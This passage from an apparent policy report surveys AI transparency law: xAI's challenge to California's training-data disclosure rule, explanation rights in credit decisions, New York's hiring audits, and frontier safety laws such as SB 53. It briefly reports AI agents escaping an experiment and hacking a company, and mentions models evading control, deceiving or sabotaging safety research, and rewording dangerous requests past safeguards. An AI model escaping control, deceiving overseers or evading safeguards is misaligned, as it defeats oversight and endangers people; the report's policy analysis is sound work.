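Hattingh accepts that xAI probably has valuable secrets, but doubts that a high-level summary would expose them. A company with an unusually efficient way of filtering data, for example, could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. Hattingh knows of no case in which a court found that a disclosure rule seized a trade secret outright. As a fallback, xAI claims that the law interferes with its property so heavily that it amounts to a taking. Companies have won on that ground before. Courts weigh the economic damage, the public purpose, and whether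 the owner could reasonably have expected the law to protect the secret.

xAI's own disclosures make its claim harder to sustain. If the summary it posted in California reveals no trade secrets and satisfies the law, then the law has taken nothing. xAI's answer is that the state might reject the summary and demand more. But the company has also published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, and whatever it disclosed there is no longer secret.

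The objection is stronger for older models. xAI began developing models in March 2023, about ten months before the bill was introduced, and it can't reverse its decision to release them in California. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the case that established trade secrets as property, the Supreme Court found no taking where Monsanto had submitted pesticide data knowing that the government could disclose it. By that reasoning, xAI has a better case for Grok-1 and Grok-2, released before the governor signed the bill in September 2024, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, released afterwards.

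xAI also disputes the public purpose. It argues that consumers care about how well a model performs, and that only competitors have the expertise to exploit facts about its data. Hattingh responds that researchers and journalists can use the facts on consumers' behalf, for instance to assess whether a model has already seen its test questions or is exposed to data poisoning. Several AI researchers made a similar point to the appeal court, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They argued that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material, among other things.

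A summary that lists only broad categories, such as "public material", reveals very little to anyone. The law's supporters tend to defend it as a light burden, but the benefits they describe would require much more detail. Naming specific datasets gives researchers something to search, but it also shows rivals which data to acquire and gives attackers a better idea of where to plant documents. The benefits and harms of disclosure are therefore hard to separate, and the dispute over trade secrets is largely about how much detail California can demand.

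### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, even when they would only have to state facts, as well as its power to silence them. The government needs a stronger reason to regulate some kinds of speech than others, and courts give it more freedom to regulate commercial speech, such as advertising and product labels.

xAI wants the most demanding test. It relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the social network X challenged a Californian law that made platforms report on how they moderated content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to those reports. xAI argues that AB 2013 likewise dictates what a company must talk about.

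Together with 28 scholars and civil society groups, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California. The nonprofit argues that the earlier law made platforms take positions on politically controversial kinds of content, whereas AB 2013 requires facts about a product, like those in a list of ingredients. It favours the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, which is the easiest test for a state to pass.

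| Test | What California has to show | Who uses or wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law serves a significant interest and is reasonably well fitted to it | The district court |
| *Zauderer* | The required facts are uncontroversial and reasonably related to a substantial interest, and the burden is not undue | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology |

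xAI has another argument for strict scrutiny, based on the legislature's stated hope that disclosure would help to "identify and mitigate biases". The company reads this as an attempt to influence the opinions its models express, by putting pressure on the data behind them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that bias in data is often a technical fault. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, for example, will make bad predictions for weekends. Both kinds of bias exist, and the legislature's phrase doesn't distinguish between them.

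The comparison with ingredients works well for most of the twelve items, since a dataset's size, dates and licences are matters of fact. It is less convincing for the two items about purpose, which cover how the data serves the system and why the developer cleaned it. Answering them involves explaining some of the company's reasoning, and xAI singles them out on appeal. The item on cleaning is also the most likely to reveal that a developer removed hazardous text.

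Even under the easier test, a disclosure rule must not be unduly burdensome. xAI says it would have to track down and summarise information about every model it has released. Its opponents note that developers already publish long documents about their models, and that xAI, recently valued at $250 billion, has continued operating since posting its California disclosure. Writing a summary seems a minor burden for a company of that size. It could be a greater burden for a small developer that has fine-tuned someone else's model and knows little about the original data.

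### How much detail is enough

A law can be unconstitutional if people can't tell what it requires. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and the summary it requires must include twelve items but is "not limited to" them. xAI complains that it cannot know whether to write "100 words or 100 pages". It also points out that one part of the law refers to data used to "train" a system and another to data used in its "development", which could include datasets that a developer considered but never trained on.

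This is xAI's most persuasive complaint about the drafting, and opponents of the law aren't the only ones to make it. *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also observes that the law leaves "high-level" undefined and makes no provision for trade secrets.

xAI predicted that the uncertainty would push developers into disclosing too much. The summaries from OpenAI and xAI suggest the opposite, which makes sense if nobody has yet penalised a developer for disclosing too little. California could fix much of the problem with a template, though OpenAI's answers to the EU's template show that a form alone won't produce detailed answers.

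### The rulings so far

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it until the case ended. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm a court could not later repair, among other things. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, Popular AI reports. On the evidence available at that early stage, he concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed. Nor had it shown that the law would affect any trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*.

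xAI therefore has to identify a secret precisely enough to convince a judge that the law would expose it, without revealing the secret itself. This is difficult but not impossible, because courts often let companies file evidence under seal.

On appeal, xAI argued that a training-data summary is not commercial speech because it does not propose a transaction. It added that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California replied that facts that help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech". The state also argued that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

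The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, took California's side. The summary of its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about generative AI, and that accurate information about products helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. The Institute wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that require companies to disclose such information, and it says California's law does not unduly burden xAI's speech. In its view, the First Amendment protects the audience's interest in information as well as the speaker's interest in staying silent.

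At the appeal hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair, since the law's list of required disclosures is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remains in force. A win for xAI at this stage would only suspend enforcement against the company while the underlying case continued.

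Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the case could still set a precedent that invalidates or weakens transparency rules across the United States, at a time when legislators have little interest in stricter ones. xAI has also sued Colorado over its AI Act. Hattingh expects laws about catastrophic risk to be safer from such challenges, because the public interest is more obvious and the laws let companies withhold trade secrets.

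### A split decision on climate disclosures

In another California disclosure case, the Ninth Circuit in November 2026 allowed the state to make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court temporarily blocked the requirements to report other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers, and to report the financial risks that climate change poses to the company.

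The surviving duties mostly concern things a company can measure or look up on its bills, while the suspended ones require more estimation and judgment. If the court divided AB 2013 similarly, it might keep the items on sources, sizes and dates and suspend those concerning purpose. Most of the law would remain in place, but developers would no longer have to explain why they had filtered their data.

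The climate case offers little guidance on trade secrets, because a company's emissions figures are unlikely to help a competitor copy its product. But it does show that the court is willing to judge the parts of a disclosure law separately, so legislators could write each requirement to stand alone.

### When honesty is expensive

Developers worry that disclosures will reach not only rivals but also copyright owners and people whose personal data was used, some of whom will have grounds to sue. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* came to about $3,000 per book, more than the maximum penalty for one violation under California's consumer law. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company infringed deliberately.

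Suppose naming a pirated collection raised the chance of another $1.5 billion settlement by one percentage point. The expected cost to the developer would be $15 million, equal to 6,000 maximum penalties. These numbers are illustrative, but the developer's lawyers would recommend naming the collection only if they were very worried about enforcement.

The state or a customer could sue a developer over a false statement, so the safest course is usually a statement that is true but too general to help a plaintiff. Admitting that the data includes some copyrighted material reveals almost nothing, but naming the website that supplied the books could start a lawsuit. The threat of litigation therefore discourages developers from disclosing the details that would make a summary useful.

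Even a court may struggle to get a full account of a model's training data. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training material for its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge was expressing doubt at a hearing and had not found that Meta withheld anything. But unlike readers of an AB 2013 summary, the plaintiffs could challenge the list before a judge with the power to order a better one.

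The risk of lawsuits also gives a developer that knows it will have to name its sources a reason to avoid pirated ones. That only works for data it has yet to collect. The law also applies retroactively to models released between 2022 and its passage. Developers can't change how they trained those models, so a candid answer adds legal risk without improving their conduct. The incentive to be vague is therefore strongest for these models, as is xAI's trade-secret claim.

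### Ways to lower the cost

Hattingh suggests that disclosure to a regulator might meet some of the public's needs without informing competitors. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered an Oregon law that works partly this way. Drug manufacturers must file reports with a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a confidential trade secret. The court treated the reports as commercial speech. xAI argues that the ruling doesn't apply to AB 2013 because the Oregon reports go to the government first, so a California law that also sent disclosures to the government first would be harder for the company to attack.

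A regulator could ask developers to disclose confidentially the names of their data collections, the proportions of each in the training mix and the details of their safety filters, which few developers would publish. But authors, journalists and independent researchers would not see the filings, so they could not catch what the regulator missed. Outside researchers found the child abuse images in LAION-5B. The approach also requires an agency with the expertise to understand the filings. Copyright owners might still seek the documents through a court, so the law would have to specify when the agency could release them.

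A simpler change would be to keep public summaries but let developers leave out trade secrets. That would answer much of xAI's objection, but it would let each company decide what counts as secret. Unless a regulator could review and reject those claims, developers could use the exemption to withhold almost anything.

Legislators could instead protect developers that disclose candidly, for instance by capping damages for the sources they name or by barring plaintiffs from using the summary as evidence. US aviation regulators offer a partial model, since they generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. But those regulators are giving up the government's own penalties, whereas protecting an AI developer from copyright suits would mean giving up other people's claims. It would also reward a company that had knowingly used pirated books, as long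 as it later admitted doing so. California couldn't do this alone, because copyright is federal law.

Limiting the protection to data collected before the disclosure law passed would avoid some of that unfairness. Developers could then be frank about older models, where the facts can no longer change, and would still have a reason to find lawful sources for new ones. Authors whose books were in the older collections would bear the burden and would have good reason to object.

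## Transparency about automated decisions

Rules on training data are new, but lawmakers have required transparency about automated decisions for decades. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and a 1995 EU directive gave people a right to know the logic behind automated decisions about them. Experience with these rules and their successors shows which disclosures help the person affected and how easily organisations can avoid making them.

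### Four disclosures about one refusal

Suppose Maria applies for a loan. The bank's algorithm scores each applicant, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 580 points. Maria gets 550.

| Factor | Rule | Bank's record of Maria | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | Same for everyone | | 500 |
| Time in current job | +2 per month | 10 months | +20 |
| Monthly income | +4 per €100 | €2,500 | +100 |
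| Share of credit card limit in use | −1 per percentage point | 30% | −30 |
| Missed payments | −40 each | 1 | −40 |
| Total | | | 550 |

In fact, Maria has never missed a payment. The bank has confused her with another customer, and with the right record she would score 590 and get the loan. Whether she discovers this depends on what the bank discloses.

If the bank published its source code, Maria would see the rules and the pass mark, but not the bank's record of her. She could enter her own figures, get 590 and realise that the bank had made a mistake. This works only because the formula is short. The code for a machine-learning model may show only how the bank trained it, and even with the weights, Maria would see thousands or millions of numbers with no obvious meaning.

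The bank could instead list the factors it uses, which are time in the job, income, card use and missed payments. Maria would learn what kinds of information count, but nothing about her own case.

An explanation of her own refusal could help Maria much more, depending on its form. If the bank said its main reasons were her short time in her job and a missed payment, she would spot the mistake immediately. The bank could instead give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. It could truthfully tell Maria that it would have approved the loan if she had been in her job for 25 months, because the extra 15 months would have added 30 points. She might then wait more than a year for a loan she should have received straight away.

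Finally, the bank could publish test results, which might show that it wrongly refuses 12% of reliable applicants under 30 and 6% of older ones. A regulator or journalist could use those figures to demand an explanation, but Maria couldn't tell from them whether her own refusal was a mistake. The figures are also hard to produce, because a bank doesn't see whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It would have to lend to a sample of them or estimate their repayment rate from other data.

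Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain why the counterfactual doesn't give Maria the grounds she needs to contest the decision. It serves recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and changes their circumstances to get a better one. The researchers show that counterfactuals and other standard explanations can reveal that a model makes mistakes somewhere among similar cases, but can't establish that it made one in this case.

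They identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a bank's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The first is wrong information about the applicant, like Maria's missed payment. The second is disagreement between models, where another equally well-supported model would have approved her. The third is relevant evidence the bank ignored, such as large savings it never asked about.

A counterfactual can be unreliable even for someone who only wants to know what to change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who assumes the bank's advice will still be valid when she is two years older. Maria's bank scores each factor separately and adds up the points, so 15 more months in her job will earn her 30 points whatever else changes. With a more complex model, the number of months she needs could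 change as she gets older, and staying longer than that could lower her score.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The GDPR has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The organisation must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. But the regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding. Legal scholars therefore disagreed about whether people had a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts.

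The EU's Court of Justice has settled much of this in two cases about credit scores. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the court held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a company's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it decisively. Otherwise the scoring company could say the lender had made the decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked.

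The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, but refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted the agency's answer.

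In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company must explain even if its algorithm is complex. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, it had to explain the difference.

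The court suggested that it might be enough to give someone a counterfactual, telling them how far a change in their data would have altered the result. Maria's bank might therefore comply with the ruling and still leave her unaware of its mistake. This fits poorly with the court's view that the main purpose of the explanation is to help people contest decisions. However, the court also noted that people have a separate right to see their personal data and check that it is correct. Maria would have to know to use that right as well.

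The court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. A country can't exempt trade secrets as a general rule, as Austrian law had done. The approach resembles the confidential disclosure to a regulator that Hattingh suggested in the dispute over California's training-data law. It prevents a company from deciding for itself what to withhold, but it gives the authorities more work, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out.

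The right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and it can be slow to use. More than five years after CK won in the Austrian court, the Court of Justice was still explaining what the agency had to tell her.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried requiring employers to publish test results instead. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers algorithms that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test each algorithm for race and gender bias every year. The employer must post the results online and tell applicants that it uses the algorithm.

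The main result is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. The law's designers hoped that applicants would avoid such employers and that employers would choose fairer tools.

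For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers explain why nobody can know how many of the employers without a posted audit report were breaking the law.

Employers decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software, and only the one that gave it more weight would have to publish an audit. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders therefore can't count the violations, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

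This discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, which might mean that the tools are fair or that employers with bad results kept them private. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case that could cost the employer far more. Developers have the same incentive to withhold a candid summary of their training data when it could help copyright owners sue.

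The law works poorly for job seekers too. The researchers found the notices and audits hard to find and use. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concluded in *New Research* that applicants can't be expected to find and use them. An applicant who did find a worrying audit often had little choice but to apply elsewhere, because employers don't have to offer another form of assessment. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book about hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in SHRM's *New York City AI law*.

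Later evidence suggests that the city's enforcement made things worse. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

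The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. These were only potential violations, so they don't give a reliable rate of non-compliance, but the gap suggests that the department missed many problems. The department has promised to enforce the law more actively. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

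### Registers of government algorithms

People affected by a government algorithm first need to know that it exists. Outsiders have often had to request information about these algorithms, with poor results. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), a review for the Open Government Partnership, describes a study of 73 US freedom-of-information requests for algorithms or source code. Agencies supplied what the requester wanted in only 21 cases. In another study, researchers sent 42 requests about six programs used for purposes such as policing and child protection. Agencies could provide both the algorithm and substantial details of its development for only one program, partly because they had often left that information with their contractors.

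Public registers are meant to make such requests less necessary. The Netherlands launched a national register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal, but no law required agencies to use it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across the central government bodies it surveyed and found only 5% of them in the register. The UK introduced a standard form for describing government algorithms in 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. By late November, its register had only nine entries, though the government added 14 more in December.

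The number of entries is hard to interpret without knowing how many algorithms the government uses. New York City also publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithms, and a city spokesperson said that the March 2026 edition documented a record number, according to City & State New York (2026). But the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so a record could reflect wider use of algorithms or better reporting. The Dutch auditors' figure is more informative because they compared the register with a separate count.

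There is little evidence about who reads the registers. Valderrama and colleagues describe a British study in which researchers asked 36 members of the public what they wanted to know about government algorithms. Participants liked Helsinki's register, which was simple and let them look up more detail. They found New York's long and hard to use, and most thought it was for academics or experts. The study led the UK to adopt two levels of detail, a short description for the public and a fuller one for specialists. It does not show whether people would look for a register if researchers had not shown them one.

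Some police staff and suppliers interviewed about the UK standard thought it would lead to more freedom-of-information requests, because journalists and academics would find out which systems to ask about. One interviewee worried that people would learn enough to become concerned but not enough to be reassured. If journalists and academics do use the registers to decide what to ask about, a short entry can be valuable even if few citizens read it.

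### What researchers had measured by 2023

Valderrama and colleagues searched more than 6,000 publications for evidence about transparency in government algorithms and based their review on 41. Few of these measured the effects of transparency, and most of those that did tested whether it made people trust an algorithm more. In one experiment, 897 Dutch participants read about an algorithm that helped refuse a visa or decide whether to search a home for evidence of welfare fraud. They considered it more trustworthy if told that it came with an explanation. Giving outsiders access to the code and data had a weaker and less consistent effect.

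Another experiment had a different result. About 200 people used a model to help them judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the researchers highlighted the words behind the model's prediction or showed its confidence level, people trusted it less, mainly when it was right, and made more mistakes.

Trust is a poor measure of safety because an explanation that persuades people to trust a biased algorithm does harm. The review found no studies of what audits or impact assessments had achieved in government. *Null Compliance*, published a year later, measured whether employers obeyed a law, which is more useful, but it couldn't determine whether the law had reduced discrimination.

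### Social media feeds and researchers' access

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, make many small decisions about each user instead of one large one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main factors these systems use and any options users have for changing those factors. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These rules help people act on the information they receive, which New York's law mostly doesn't do.

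An individual can't tell from their own feed whether a platform recommends self-harm videos to thousands of teenagers. The Act therefore requires the largest platforms to let qualified researchers study data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study risks to society. The platforms must assess these risks every year and pay for independent audits.

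On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X had misled users with its blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy, had failed to keep a usable archive of advertisements, and had obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these findings concerned how X explained its feed.

The company had published much of the feed's source code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, but had left out the training data and the models' weights. Researchers could read how the program combined its predictions about each post, but they couldn't run it to see what it would show people. They needed data from X to find that out, and the Commission later fined the company for obstructing researchers' access to it.

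### Would people exploit the rules?

Organisations often object that people will exploit a decision rule once they know it. A tax authority that published exactly what triggers an audit would help people evade tax.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that this can happen but argue that it is much rarer than organisations suggest. An algorithm usually can't measure what the organisation cares about, such as whether Maria will repay, so it uses proxies such as how long she has had her job. Disclosure makes serious gaming possible only if the proxies are imperfect enough to exploit, the disclosure concerns something people can change, the change is worthwhile for them, and it improves their result without making them any more deserving.

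Card use is easy to fake, unlike time in a job. An applicant with Maria's score and a real missed payment could borrow from a friend, clear the card balance the day before applying and run it up again afterwards. Card use would fall from 30% to zero, adding 30 points and bringing the score to exactly 580. That would be gaming, but if Maria did the same, Cofone and Strandburg would call it error correction because she deserved the loan all along.

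The bank could keep the rule secret, or it could base the rule on average card use over the past year. The average would be harder to manipulate and would probably predict repayment better. Cofone and Strandburg make the same point about a charity that wants to hire committed people. Plenty of applicants would volunteer for ten hours to get a job, but few would volunteer for ten hours a week for five years unless they cared about the work.

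They therefore tie disclosure to how accurate the proxies are. An accurate algorithm is usually hard to game, so an organisation that wants to keep it secret should have to explain why it is an exception. One exception is a proxy whose link to what it predicts is arbitrary, such as a bar where only gang members meet, since the gang can move. If an algorithm is very inaccurate, gaming can hardly make it worse, and people who change their behaviour may be correcting its mistakes. The case for secrecy is strongest for algorithms of moderate accuracy, but the organisation should still have to show that gaming is more likely than error correction.

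Organisations would start by publishing error rates, which reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat. The rates would show how often the algorithm wrongly favours people, how often it wrongly rejects them, and whether either rate differs between groups. An organisation would have to justify any large unexplained difference, like the one between younger and older applicants at Maria's bank, and might have to disclose more. The public might see only the error rates while a regulator examined the code.

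The proposal answers the gaming objection well in principle, but it depends on somebody knowing which decisions were wrong. New York's impact ratios don't identify wrong decisions, because they compare how often a tool selects people from each group and don't count the qualified people it rejects. Organisations would also calculate their own error rates, and one with something to hide could define errors in a way that makes its rate look low, so an outside auditor would have to check the figures.

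Evidence of gaming is scarce. Valderrama and colleagues found no reported cases involving government algorithms, although governments had disclosed so little that people had few chances to try. The worry has some basis outside government, where an industry helps websites rank higher in search results.

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations that use them how accurate the systems are. Public authorities will also have to register their use of many such systems in an EU database. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 10's requirements for representative data, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

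### What carries over to general-purpose models

The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision even when a general-purpose model makes it, for example when an employer has a chatbot reject job applicants without meaningful human review. The employer may struggle to provide one. The Court of Justice requires it to explain the procedure "actually applied", but if the employer asks the chatbot for its reasons, the answer might be a plausible story that doesn't match how the model produced the result. A better method would be to change one detail of the application, run it many times and see how often the result changes.

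Developers of general-purpose AI models can report meaningful error rates only for well-defined tasks. A credit model has one task, and lenders can later check whether the people who got loans repaid them. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single figure to describe its accuracy. But its developer could report how often its safeguards let through requests for help with biological weapons, and how often they block harmless questions about biology. These are the same two kinds of error that Cofone and Strandburg want lenders and employers to publish.

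The gaming objection is much stronger for such safeguards than for credit scores. Someone seeking a dangerous recipe can easily reword the request without becoming any less dangerous, so all four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions can hold. This is a good reason to show the exact rules only to auditors, but a much weaker reason to hide how often the safeguards fail, since an attacker learns little from the failure rate.

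New York's experience with discretion also applies to AI developers. If they can decide for themselves whether a disclosure law covers a model, outsiders can't tell whether a missing disclosure is legal. The EU's training-data rule already has a mild version of this problem, because readers can't be sure whether OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna also covers GPT-5.6 Sol.

Individual explanations carry over least to other AI risks. Maria knows that the bank refused her and has a strong reason to find out why. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the future victims receive no decision to contest and may not know the model exists. Regulators, auditors and researchers would have to ask questions on their behalf before anyone was harmed.

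## Safety disclosures by frontier developers and what they leave uncovered

Future victims of an AI-assisted attack can't ask a developer for an explanation, so some governments now require the largest developers to describe their models' dangers in advance and report serious incidents. California passed the first US law of this kind in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar ones, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an experiment and hacked another company, but California officials decided that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

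### What California's SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

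The law covers only "catastrophic risk", which the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines narrowly. It means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover biased hiring tools or leaked personal data.

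A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company chooses its own commitments but must then keep them. If it makes a significant change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

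Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time they release it. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

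Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Cal OES can let developers follow federal reporting rules instead if those are at least as strict, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

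SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer on another team who found a worrying test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law.

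Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, that cap equals 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### New York's law and the EU's code

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. It would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the bill much closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and is setting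 up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that signs gives the AI Office its full safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The public gets summaries at most, so the EU relies much more than California on a regulator to read the documents.

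| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and safety code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
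| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |

### The first complaint under SB 53

Most of the large developers already had a framework, so publishing one was easy. California's legislature noted this when it passed the law, but found that some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. It is harder to find out whether a company follows its framework.

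The first public accusation that a developer had violated California's new AI safety law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

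OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

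The dispute reveals a weakness in SB 53, which makes a company's own promises binding. A company that writes an unclear promise can later choose the reading that suits it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. At a legislative hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

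### The attack on Hugging Face

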